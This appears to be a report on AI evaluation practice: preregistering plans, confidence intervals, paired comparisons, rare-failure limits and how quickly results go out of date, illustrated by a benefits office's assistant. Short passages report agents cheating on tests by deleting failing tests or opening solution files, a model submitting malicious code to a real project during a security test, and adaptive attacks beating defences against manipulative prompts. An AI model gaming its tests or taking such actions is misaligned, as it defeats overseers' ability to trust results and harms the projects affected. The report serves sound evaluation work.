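| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, technical objectives, resources, constraints and risks | Sets a threshold of 85% for each kind of enquiry |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare possible methods, justify a choice and specify the analysis | Chooses past enquiries and an automated grader |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, circulate it for comment and register it (step 3.2) | Publishes a dated plan |
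| 4. Data collection | Set up and pilot the test, run it in full and prepare the data | Tries 40 other enquiries, then runs the 400 |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions | Calculates pass rates and checks the grader |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process, decide what to do next and complete the registration (step 6.4) | Publishes the report with a list of deviations |

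Evaluators register the evaluation at least twice. At step 3.2, they submit everything from the first three phases except sensitive details. They may make this plan public or share it only with chosen people, such as a review board. At step 6.4, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan. They can return to earlier phases as needed, and a team that works in short cycles can register each new version.

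Departures from the plan are normal. Starace had planned to turn on the models' reasoning modes but left them off because the costs were unpredictable. Starace had also planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools and to submit answers to a separate hidden test, but did neither. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy, then realised that they measured factual recall. The registration left a record of this mistake, and Gringras registered an addendum with a new sycophancy test, keeping the old questions as a comparison.

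### What one published study left out

Carro and colleagues applied their protocol to five published studies, none of which had registered a plan. For three of them, they went through all six phases and noted what was missing. They caution that they may have misread some details, and the studies predate the protocol.

A 2024 study of mathematical reasoning by Didolkar and colleagues had the most gaps. They had GPT-4 label mathematics problems by the skill each one required. When a model faced a new problem, they showed it worked examples that used the same skill. On MATH, a set of hard problems, this improved on ordinary step-by-step prompting by 11.6%. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.31%.

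Carro and colleagues found that the paper did not explain why the temperature was 1.0 in some experiments and 0.2 in others. It reported no contamination check, data preparation, standard errors or confidence intervals. It also named no limitations of the evaluation itself.

These omissions weaken some results more than others. If the researchers used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the improvement there was about 17 correct answers. At a temperature of 1.0, a model's answers vary from run to run, so a reader can't tell whether that improvement came from the method or from chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gain on MATH. Contamination might have inflated the scores both with and without the new method, in which case the comparison could still be sound. With a fuller record, readers wouldn't have to work this out for themselves.

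### Objections to registering a plan

One objection to registration is that it takes effort. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly shifts work earlier, since evaluators have to choose an analysis at some point. Choosing it early may reveal that the test has too few questions while there is still time to add some. They concede that their protocol can take more resources than alternatives, because evaluators must keep records throughout. A two-page plan would give a small office most of the benefit.

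Carro and colleagues say that evaluators who register a plan may still explore as much as they like, including following up surprises, provided they say which analyses they planned. If the office noticed afterwards that the assistant did badly on questions about shared tenancies, it should report this as something to test again.

Evaluators could also run the test first and register the "plan" afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes, which is awkward if the work is already finished. This argument is convincing only if somebody reviews the plan. A dated private file offers much weaker protection. Evaluators could add the provider's usage records, which would show when the model received the first test question.

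Carro and colleagues exclude rushed evaluations, routine evaluations and purely exploratory work from the protocol's scope. They also say that it is less suited to studies of how AI changes people's performance, which need methods from psychology and the social sciences. The protocol is most useful when the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit or a high-stakes decision.

### Extra conditions for agents

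An agent can take actions that a model answering written questions can't. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models can score well without solving the task, for example by finding the answers online, deleting a test that their code fails or opening a leftover solution file. A report on an agent should therefore say whether it had internet access, which files and accounts it could reach, and how evaluators blocked its access to everything else.

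The report should also explain how evaluators looked for cheating and what they did when they found it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 10 of those 60. Its score is 60% if evaluators ignore the cheating, 50% if they count those 10 tasks as failures and about 56% if they exclude them (50 of 90). Counting them as failures seems the best default, since the agent didn't do what the tasks required, but readers need to know how many cases of cheating there were whichever rule evaluators use.

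Reports should also describe safeguards, the measures developers add to stop a model from giving harmful help. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to specify which ones were active and how evaluators adapted to them. If a model scores low on a dangerous task with safeguards on, it may lack the ability or may only have refused. With safeguards off, the score is better evidence of ability but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

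The conditions of a test limit what its findings cover. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result is evidence about the model under those conditions, but it doesn't establish how often the model would do this with its safeguards on. Without internet access, the model could not have reached the project.

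### The benefits office's entry

The office's assistant answers questions and takes no actions, so its procedures entry can be fairly short.

> The office published its plan on the city's website on 2 March and ran the test on 9 March. It tested version 4.1 of the complete assistant, with the supplier's standard instructions and filters and the housing rules in force on the test date. The assistant could search those rules but not the internet. The supplier set the temperature at 0.3 and would not say which engine the assistant uses. Caseworkers sorted last year's written enquiries in English into routine and complex. Staff removed 150 that the supplier had used to set up the assistant, then drew 300 routine and 100 complex enquiries at random. The office chose this split to include enough complex enquiries, so the overall pass rate of 83% does not estimate the rate in a normal week. Staff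 spent two days trying the assistant on 40 other enquiries. They did not change its instructions, because the test is meant to show how it performs as supplied. After the test, a caseworker read all 68 failed answers. Four were refusals, which count as failures. The office excluded no answers.

A second table lists what the office planned and what it did.

| Plan | What happened | Effect on the results |
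|---|---|---|
| Limit answers to 300 tokens | Staff raised the limit to 800 after the pilot, in which 9 of 40 answers were cut off | None of the 400 answers reached the new limit |
| Ask each question three times | Staff asked each question once, because the test account allowed only 500 answers | The office can't say how much the pass rate varies between runs |
| Repeat a question only if no answer arrives | Seven questions timed out, and staff repeated them once | Counting them as failures would have lowered the pass rate by less than two points |
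| Apply the 85% threshold to the grader's marks | The office corrected the marks after finding that the grader was too lenient | The routine pass rate fell from 90% to 88%. The lower end of its confidence interval fell from about 86% to about 82%, so the whole interval no longer lay above 85%, as the office's rule requires |

The correction to the grader's marks is the deviation most open to challenge, because the office chose it after seeing the results and it reversed the decision on routine enquiries. The supplier could reasonably complain that the office had changed the rules. The office can answer by publishing the caseworkers' marks and the pass rates before and after the correction, and by including the correction in its plan for the next test.

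## How should a report state the uncertainty of its results?

ISED wants almost all evaluations to include a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the results. But evaluators can calculate more than one interval for the same score, and the right one depends on what they want the score to describe.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things that an accuracy of 83% could mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

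Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy each need their own interval. If the assistant always gave the same answers to the same questions, one run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because the benchmark's 400 enquiries might have been unusually easy.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models that never change their answers. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions. But a model's number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model would do better on new questions.

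Benchmark accuracy is the right target when only the questions on the test matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The office needs generalized accuracy because residents will send it new enquiries.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them together from all the answers. A simple version is:

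log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, so it can estimate accuracy on questions that weren't in the test.

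They tried this on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the report, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from a simple average, but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore read a real lead on the benchmark as a lead on new questions when the evidence doesn't support that.

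The method also revealed patterns that the averages hid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical validity. Compared with the logical validity task, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their results varied more from question to question. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

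The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, and NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these. With one assistant and one answer per question, the office couldn't tell a hard question from an unlucky answer, so a simpler method makes more sense.

### From 332 passes to an interval

The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion:

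(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.83, n = 400 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 86%. This treats the 400 enquiries as one random sample from enquiries with the same mix of routine and complex cases. If the office repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the pass rate for all such enquiries.

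Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. For 400 questions, this gives almost the same interval as the Wilson formula, but it works badly on small tests. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For the office's 100 complex enquiries, the Wilson interval runs from 52% to 71%.

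Both formulas assume that evaluators drew each question independently. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask several questions about one passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error about three times larger on DROP, a reading test, but only 10% larger on another, RACE-H. The effect can be larger still when evaluators repeat a few set-ups many times. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times wider.

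The office drew individual enquiries at random, so it doesn't need this adjustment. If staff had picked 100 residents and taken four enquiries from each, the answers to one resident might have tended to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 400 answers would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval would run from 74% to 89%.

Asking each question more than once averages out the randomness in the answers, but not the randomness in which questions the evaluators drew. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

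Evaluators who ask each question several times have to average the scores for each question before they calculate the interval. If the office asked its 400 questions five times and treated the results as 2,000 independent answers, it would report an interval of 81% to 85%, which is too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature just to make its scores steadier, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

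### Comparing two systems

Suppose the office gives the same 400 enquiries to a rival supplier's assistant, and the grader passes 348 answers, or 87%. If the office treats the results as independent samples, the standard error of the 4-point gap is:

√(0.83 × 0.17/400 + 0.87 × 0.13/400) ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval for the gap is then about −1 to 9 points. Since this includes zero, the office couldn't rule out that the assistants are equally good.

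But both assistants answered the same questions, so the office can compare them question by question.

| | Rival passes | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assistant passes** | 318 | 14 |
| **First assistant fails** | 30 | 38 |

The assistants had the same result on 356 questions, which can't favour either of them. The rival did better on 30 of the other 44. The paired standard error uses these disagreements:

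√(((30 + 14)/400 − 0.04²)/400) ≈ 0.016

The interval for the gap is now about 1 to 7 points. The rival is probably better on enquiries like these, although its advantage could be too small to justify changing supplier.

ISED warns that when two models score 83 and 87 out of 100 and their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. The caution is sensible, but overlap isn't a reliable test of whether two models differ. The office's two intervals also overlap (79% to 86% and 83% to 90%), yet the paired comparison favours the rival.

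Pairing two models' answers to each question and averaging over repeats together allow a comparison to detect smaller gaps. For two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8, and adding repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A report should publish the result for each question, or at least the number of disagreements, because readers can't do a paired analysis from the two scores alone. If a report gives neither, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many models, that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one score. For a score of 83% on 400 questions, the gap must be about 3.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

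A report that finds no significant difference should also state how large a difference the test could have detected. At the disagreement rate in the table, the office would need about 530 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. Evaluators can do this calculation, called a power analysis, before the test, using disagreement rates from earlier data.

### Does the system succeed every time?

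Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task, using a score called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2s − 1)²

Here s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. An assistant that passes the same 332 questions on every run would score 1, while one with an 83% chance of passing each question would score about 0.44. If five residents asked the second assistant the same question, all five would get a passing answer about 39% of the time.

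A consistency score means little unless the report also gives the number of runs. After a single run, s can only be 0 or 1, so every system looks perfectly consistent. After five runs, the second assistant's score would still be too high, at about 0.55 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature set to zero where possible. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. These differences may not be the same size for other agents, because the study used only one scaffold for each benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so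 anyone citing their figures should use the published version.

Princeton University's comment on NIST AI 800-2 recommends reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, alongside the average. It also recommends stating whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if somebody reviews its output, but not if it acts alone.

### Systematic error

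A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for systematic error, which pushes the results in one direction however many questions the evaluators ask. If the office had graded 40,000 answers and again found that 83% passed, its interval would shrink to between 82.6% and 83.4%. Yet the caseworkers' marks suggest that the grader is too lenient and that the true figure is about 78%.

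Evaluators can make the interval reflect some choices it usually leaves out, such as which AI judge to use, by varying them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges assess 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included such choices.

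Adding questions can make this problem worse. The usual interval shrinks as the test grows, but the variation from the choice of judge doesn't, so the interval misses the true value more often. In the safety test, using three judges and three prompt wordings would have cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, most of the variance came from the questions. Messing therefore suggests running a small pilot to find out which choices matter before spending the full budget.

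Even this wider interval can't show that the judges are right, since all three could pass the same wrong answers.

A report should list the systematic errors it can't correct and state whether each one probably raises or lowers the score. For example, leaving out telephone enquiries probably makes the office's pass rate too high, because callers' problems may be harder to describe.

### Rare failures

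Some failures are too serious to count as just another wrong answer. For the benefits office, one would be revealing a resident's details to somebody else. The Princeton researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average.

Suppose the assistant did this in none of the 400 answers. The office still can't conclude that it never will. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an upper limit by finding the failure rate, u, at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

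(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 400, u is about 0.75%. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", which sets the limit at 3/n. If the office handles 20,000 enquiries a year, a rate of 0.75% would mean 150 disclosures. "We found no disclosures in 400 answers, so the rate is probably below 0.75%" is much more informative than "we found no disclosures".

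The limit falls slowly, and the office would need about 30,000 clean answers to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. A test of 400 answers would come out clean 96% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and 99.6% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000, so a clean result hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalises this to any limited number of roughly independent trials, showing that there is a harm rate below which a clean result isn't informative evidence of safety. It is still an open question whether testers who adapt their prompts as they go can do better.

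Evaluators can't always get around this by testing safeguards separately. Suppose the assistant and a privacy filter each pass 400 tests without a failure, and a disclosure happens only if both fail. Multiplying the two limits gives about 1 in 18,000, but this assumes the failures are independent, and an unusual name might confuse both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't need this assumption. For the office it would be about 0.37%, the same as for 800 failure-free tests of the complete system.

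The tests also need different prompts and repeats of each one. A prompt that causes a failure 5% of the time will pass a single trial 95% of the time, while 20 trials have about a 64% chance of exposing the failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of responses even at temperature zero. But 400 repeats of ten prompts would be poor evidence about other prompts, so the office couldn't apply the 0.75% limit to enquiries in general.

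Any estimate of rare failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation with narrower and broader definitions of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Counting gibberish as a failure would therefore add many predicted incidents for GPT-OSS and hardly any for Gemma. Such predictions apply only if real queries resemble the test prompts.

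Finally, evaluators have to be able to spot failures. If the office's reviewers notice only 70% of disclosures, the limit after 400 apparently clean answers rises from 0.75% to about 1.1%.

### The benefits office's entry

| What to state | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of sampling | Individual written enquiries in English from last year, which staff drew at random within the routine and complex groups. The results estimate pass rates on similar enquiries. |
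| Intervals (95%) | By the grader's marks, 90% of routine answers pass (86% to 93%) and 62% of complex answers (52% to 71%). After correction for the grader's errors, the rates are 88% (82% to 94%) and 47% (30% to 65%). |
| Repeats | One answer per question. The office can't say how consistent the assistant is. |
| Clustering | No adjustment, because staff did not draw enquiries in groups. |
| Comparison method | A rival assistant answered the same 400 enquiries. By the grader's marks, it scored 4 points higher in a paired comparison (1 to 7). The office has not checked whether the grader is equally lenient with both. |
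| Rare failures | No answer revealed another resident's details. For enquiries with the test's mix, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.75%, assuming that reviewers would have noticed every case. |
| Outside the intervals | Mistakes by the caseworkers who checked the grader, differences between written enquiries and live conversations, and any change after the test on 9 March. |

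## How long do results stay applicable, and how should a report say so?

The benefits office tested its assistant on 9 March. By December, the supplier may have replaced the underlying model, the city may have changed its housing rules, and residents may be asking about different problems. The office's confidence intervals don't account for these changes.

NIST expects some evaluations to need regular repeats or continuous checks. A result can go out of date because the system or the world around it changes, the test stops working as it used to, or people learn to get more out of the same model. The office can correct for some of these changes with arithmetic but has to test again for others.

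### Changes to the system

An organisation that uses a model through an online service requests it by name, and the provider decides which model, filters and settings lie behind that name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how this can affect a year-old result. In September 2025, Facchini asked four language models to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later, so Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again.

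GPT-4.1 still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A preference for founders with French names, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. Another run five weeks later gave a rough idea of how much the model ordinarily varies. The one-year change was about ten times as large as the five-week change for elite universities and four times as large for French names. Facchini can't tell from the outputs whether the provider swapped the model or only changed how it ran.

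Providers had retired two of the other models, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. Their successors also favoured elite founders, though sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

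The preference for elite founders appeared in all 16 of the runs that used this pitch, so the general finding lasted much longer than any of the figures. A report could likewise distinguish a general finding, such as "the assistant does worse on complex enquiries", which may hold through several updates, from a figure such as "62%", which may change with the next update.

Customers may get little warning before a model changes. In the documents that Facchini analysed, notice periods for retiring established models ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of giving six months' notice but gave three months for a model in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash while keeping the old name in use. It announced this in a changelog, which customers could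 easily miss.

Safeguards can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An evaluator who recorded only the model's version would have missed a change that could affect how often the system refuses requests. New tools can matter as much. If the supplier let the office's assistant search the internet, it might start quoting another city's deadlines.

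Evaluators can prepare for these changes by recording the model's full name, the version returned with each answer, the filters and tools, and any retirement date the provider has announced. They should also keep a fixed set of questions and run it twice at the start. The office asked each question only once, so if the pass rate is three points lower in June, the office won't know whether the assistant has changed or its scores always vary that much.

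### Changes around the system

Residents may change what they ask, partly because of the assistant itself. If they learn that it handles simple questions well, for example, they may stop phoning about those and leave staff with the hard ones. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists this kind of adaptation among the reasons that evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. It also argues that evidence often loses its value in sudden steps. A new eligibility rule, for instance, could make an answer wrong overnight.

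Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the time-sensitive questions from five popular tests of factual knowledge and compared the stored answers with current ones they found online. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. One test still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini lost marks for giving the current answer.

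The lookup program was right about 90% of the time in a manual check, so some of the mismatches are probably its own mistakes. The percentages also leave out questions whose answers never change, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. A test's age was a poor guide to how outdated it was. BoolQ, released in 2019, had the worst result, while TriviaQA, released two years earlier, had 37% of its time-sensitive answers out of date. The office would learn more by noting which housing rule each answer depends on than the year of the enquiry.

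Attackers are harder to plan for because they respond to the defences they meet. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published tests of 12 defences against prompts designed to make models misbehave. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A report on safeguards should list the attacks testers tried, the effort they spent and the date, because a low success rate is weak evidence about attacks invented later.

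### Changes to the test

A test is saturated when the leading systems score so close together near the top that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks with an index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. On a test with 400 questions, it would be about 0.94 for scores of 94% and 92%, and about 0.07 for scores of 90% and 70%.

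By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root, so that 400 questions count as 20, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. With the full 400, the index in the first example would be 0.29, which counts as low. They report that using the full number left the order of the benchmarks much the same but kept only 18% of them in the same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable.

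About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private had no clear effect on saturation, though only four benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

A saturated test can still give an accurate score. If the office's assistant got 99% on a good test of deadlines, it may have mastered deadlines. The test would be useless only for choosing between the assistant and another system with the same score. To prepare for this, a report can give the scores of other leading systems and state how close together the scores would have to be before evaluators retire the test.

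Contamination also gets worse with time, because newer models train on newer material. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found signs of this with research papers whose acceptance decisions were already public. Given only the titles, Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct first author of 27 papers and never gave a wrong name. An older version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 of the decided papers it reported recognising, compared with an expected five. Testing an AI reviewer on old decisions could therefore measure memory rather than judgement. A model's reports of what it remembers are also unreliable, since Opus 4.6 reported recognising papers that first appeared months after its release.

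ISED recommends keeping some test questions out of public releases as a control. Suppose the office published a random half of its questions, and next year's assistant scored 95% on those and 82% on the rest. The gap would be a strong sign that the assistant had seen the published questions. The office can make this comparison only if it records now which questions it published.

### When the grader changes

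Updating an automated grader can change a score even if the system under test stays the same. Guo asked AI models to review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60 submissions. When Guo ran the same version twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most five switched between acceptance and rejection.

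The order of the papers changed much less. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A buyer who used the grader to compare two assistants might therefore reach a similar conclusion after the update. The office compares its assistant with a fixed threshold of 85%, so the update would be much more likely to change its conclusion.

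Newer graders are sometimes more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how older and newer versions of three models graded a fixed set of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, and it was unclear whether the newer Gemma model was stricter or more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from the older version's. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a reader who checked only the comments would have missed the problem.

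Zhang and Yang recommend a different repair for each way a new grader can change the scores. If all the scores have moved up or down but the order is the same, evaluators can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, they have to regrade the answers. If the new grader gives nearly every answer the same score, they shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 200 grader calls on items of known quality are enough to tell which has happened. The items should come from the evaluators' own field, since the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still separate good code from bad.

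The office can run this check using the 200 assistant answers its caseworkers already marked by hand. A new version of the grader can mark the same answers, and staff can then recalculate how often it passes wrong answers and fails right ones. The office should save the answers along with the marks so that the new grader can mark them.

### Better ways to use the same model

Results can also go out of date because people get better at elicitation. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, software that lets a model open files, edit code and run tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, when it received some relevant files and had to propose a fix directly. With SWE-agent, it solved 12.5%. The first figure understated what the same model could do by a factor of more than nine.

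This mainly affects findings that a model can't do something. If evaluators have shown that a model can write working malware, better tools won't undo the finding, but if they tried and failed, somebody may succeed next month. A report should present a low score on a dangerous task as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and give the date and the methods the evaluators tried. The office has less to worry about because it tested a finished product, and residents are unlikely to rebuild it.

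### What the office can calculate and what it must test again

The easiest change to deal with is a different mix of enquiries. The overall pass rate is a weighted average:

overall pass rate = routine share × routine pass rate + complex share × complex pass rate

If half of the enquiries were complex, the grader's marks would give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 62% = 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 81%. This interval is wider than the one for the original mix because only 100 complex answers now carry half of the weight. Correcting for the grader's leniency lowers the estimate to about 68%.

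This calculation assumes that the assistant is as accurate as before within each group, which could easily be wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 complex questions combined two rules and the other 40 were about appeals, and the assistant passed 45 of the two-rule questions (75%) and 17 of the appeals questions (42.5%). If the city then sent out thousands of refusal letters and appeals rose to 70% of complex enquiries, the pass rate on complex enquiries would fall from 62% to 52%. With an even mix of routine and complex enquiries, the overall rate would be 71% instead of 76%.

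The office can make this second calculation only if it kept the topic and result of every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records, partly because readers who see only an average can't tell whether a rise reflects better ability, saturation or contamination.

A change in the law is different because it makes part of the answer key wrong. Suppose the city cuts the time limit for challenging a decision from 28 days to 14, and 60 of the 400 questions depend on that limit. In March, the assistant passed 42 of those 60 and 290 of the other 340. Reweighting can't help, because the office has no results under the new rule. The assistant can search the city's rules, so it might now give the right deadline, or it might repeat the wrong one from an old leaflet.

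The old results still limit the range of possible pass rates. The assistant would pass 72.5% of the 400 questions if it now failed all 60, and 87.5% if it passed them all. To find the actual rate, staff have to rewrite the 60 model answers and ask those questions again. They can keep the other 340 results if nothing else has changed. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) supports this kind of partial reuse. Evaluators can often keep their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but a material change to the system requires new evidence about its outputs.

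| Change | Can the office calculate the effect? | What to record in advance |
|---|---|---|
| More complex enquiries | Yes, if accuracy within each group stays the same | Pass rate and number of questions for each group |
| More appeals among complex enquiries | Yes, if accuracy on each topic stays the same | Topic and result for every question |
| New housing rule | Only upper and lower limits, until staff retest the affected questions | The rule behind each answer |
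| Telephone calls or another language | No | The channels and languages in the test |
| New model, tool or filter | No | Versions, tools, filters and a fixed set of questions |
| New version of the grader | Sometimes, after it marks the saved answers | The answers and the caseworkers' marks |
| New kind of attack | No | The attacks that testers tried, with dates |

### Dates, conditions, triggers and monitoring

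The simplest way to state durability is to give an expiry date. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) proposes shorter periods that depend on the quality of the evidence, such as weeks for ratings by crowdworkers and months for a controlled study. After the expiry date, readers should treat the result as uncertain rather than disproved.

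An expiry date is easy to understand and enforce, but it has little to do with why results stop applying. The city could change its rules the day after the report comes out, or leave them alone for three years. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) likewise describes its own scheme as a proposal for deciding what to review, which has not been validated as an expiry schedule. Dates are still a useful backstop. Facchini's model changed without any announcement, and only a scheduled repeat of the evaluation would have revealed it.

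A list of conditions is more precise. The office could write that its results apply to version 4.1, to written enquiries in English and to the rules in force on 9 March. The list takes almost no effort to write, but readers have to check whether the conditions still hold, and a manager may have no way of knowing which version the supplier is running.

A report can list re-evaluation triggers, which are events or measured thresholds after which nobody should rely on the results without a new test. The reporting format in *Evaluation Cards* has a field for triggers, such as a shift in performance, saturation, contamination or a change to the system, and includes what happens when one occurs.

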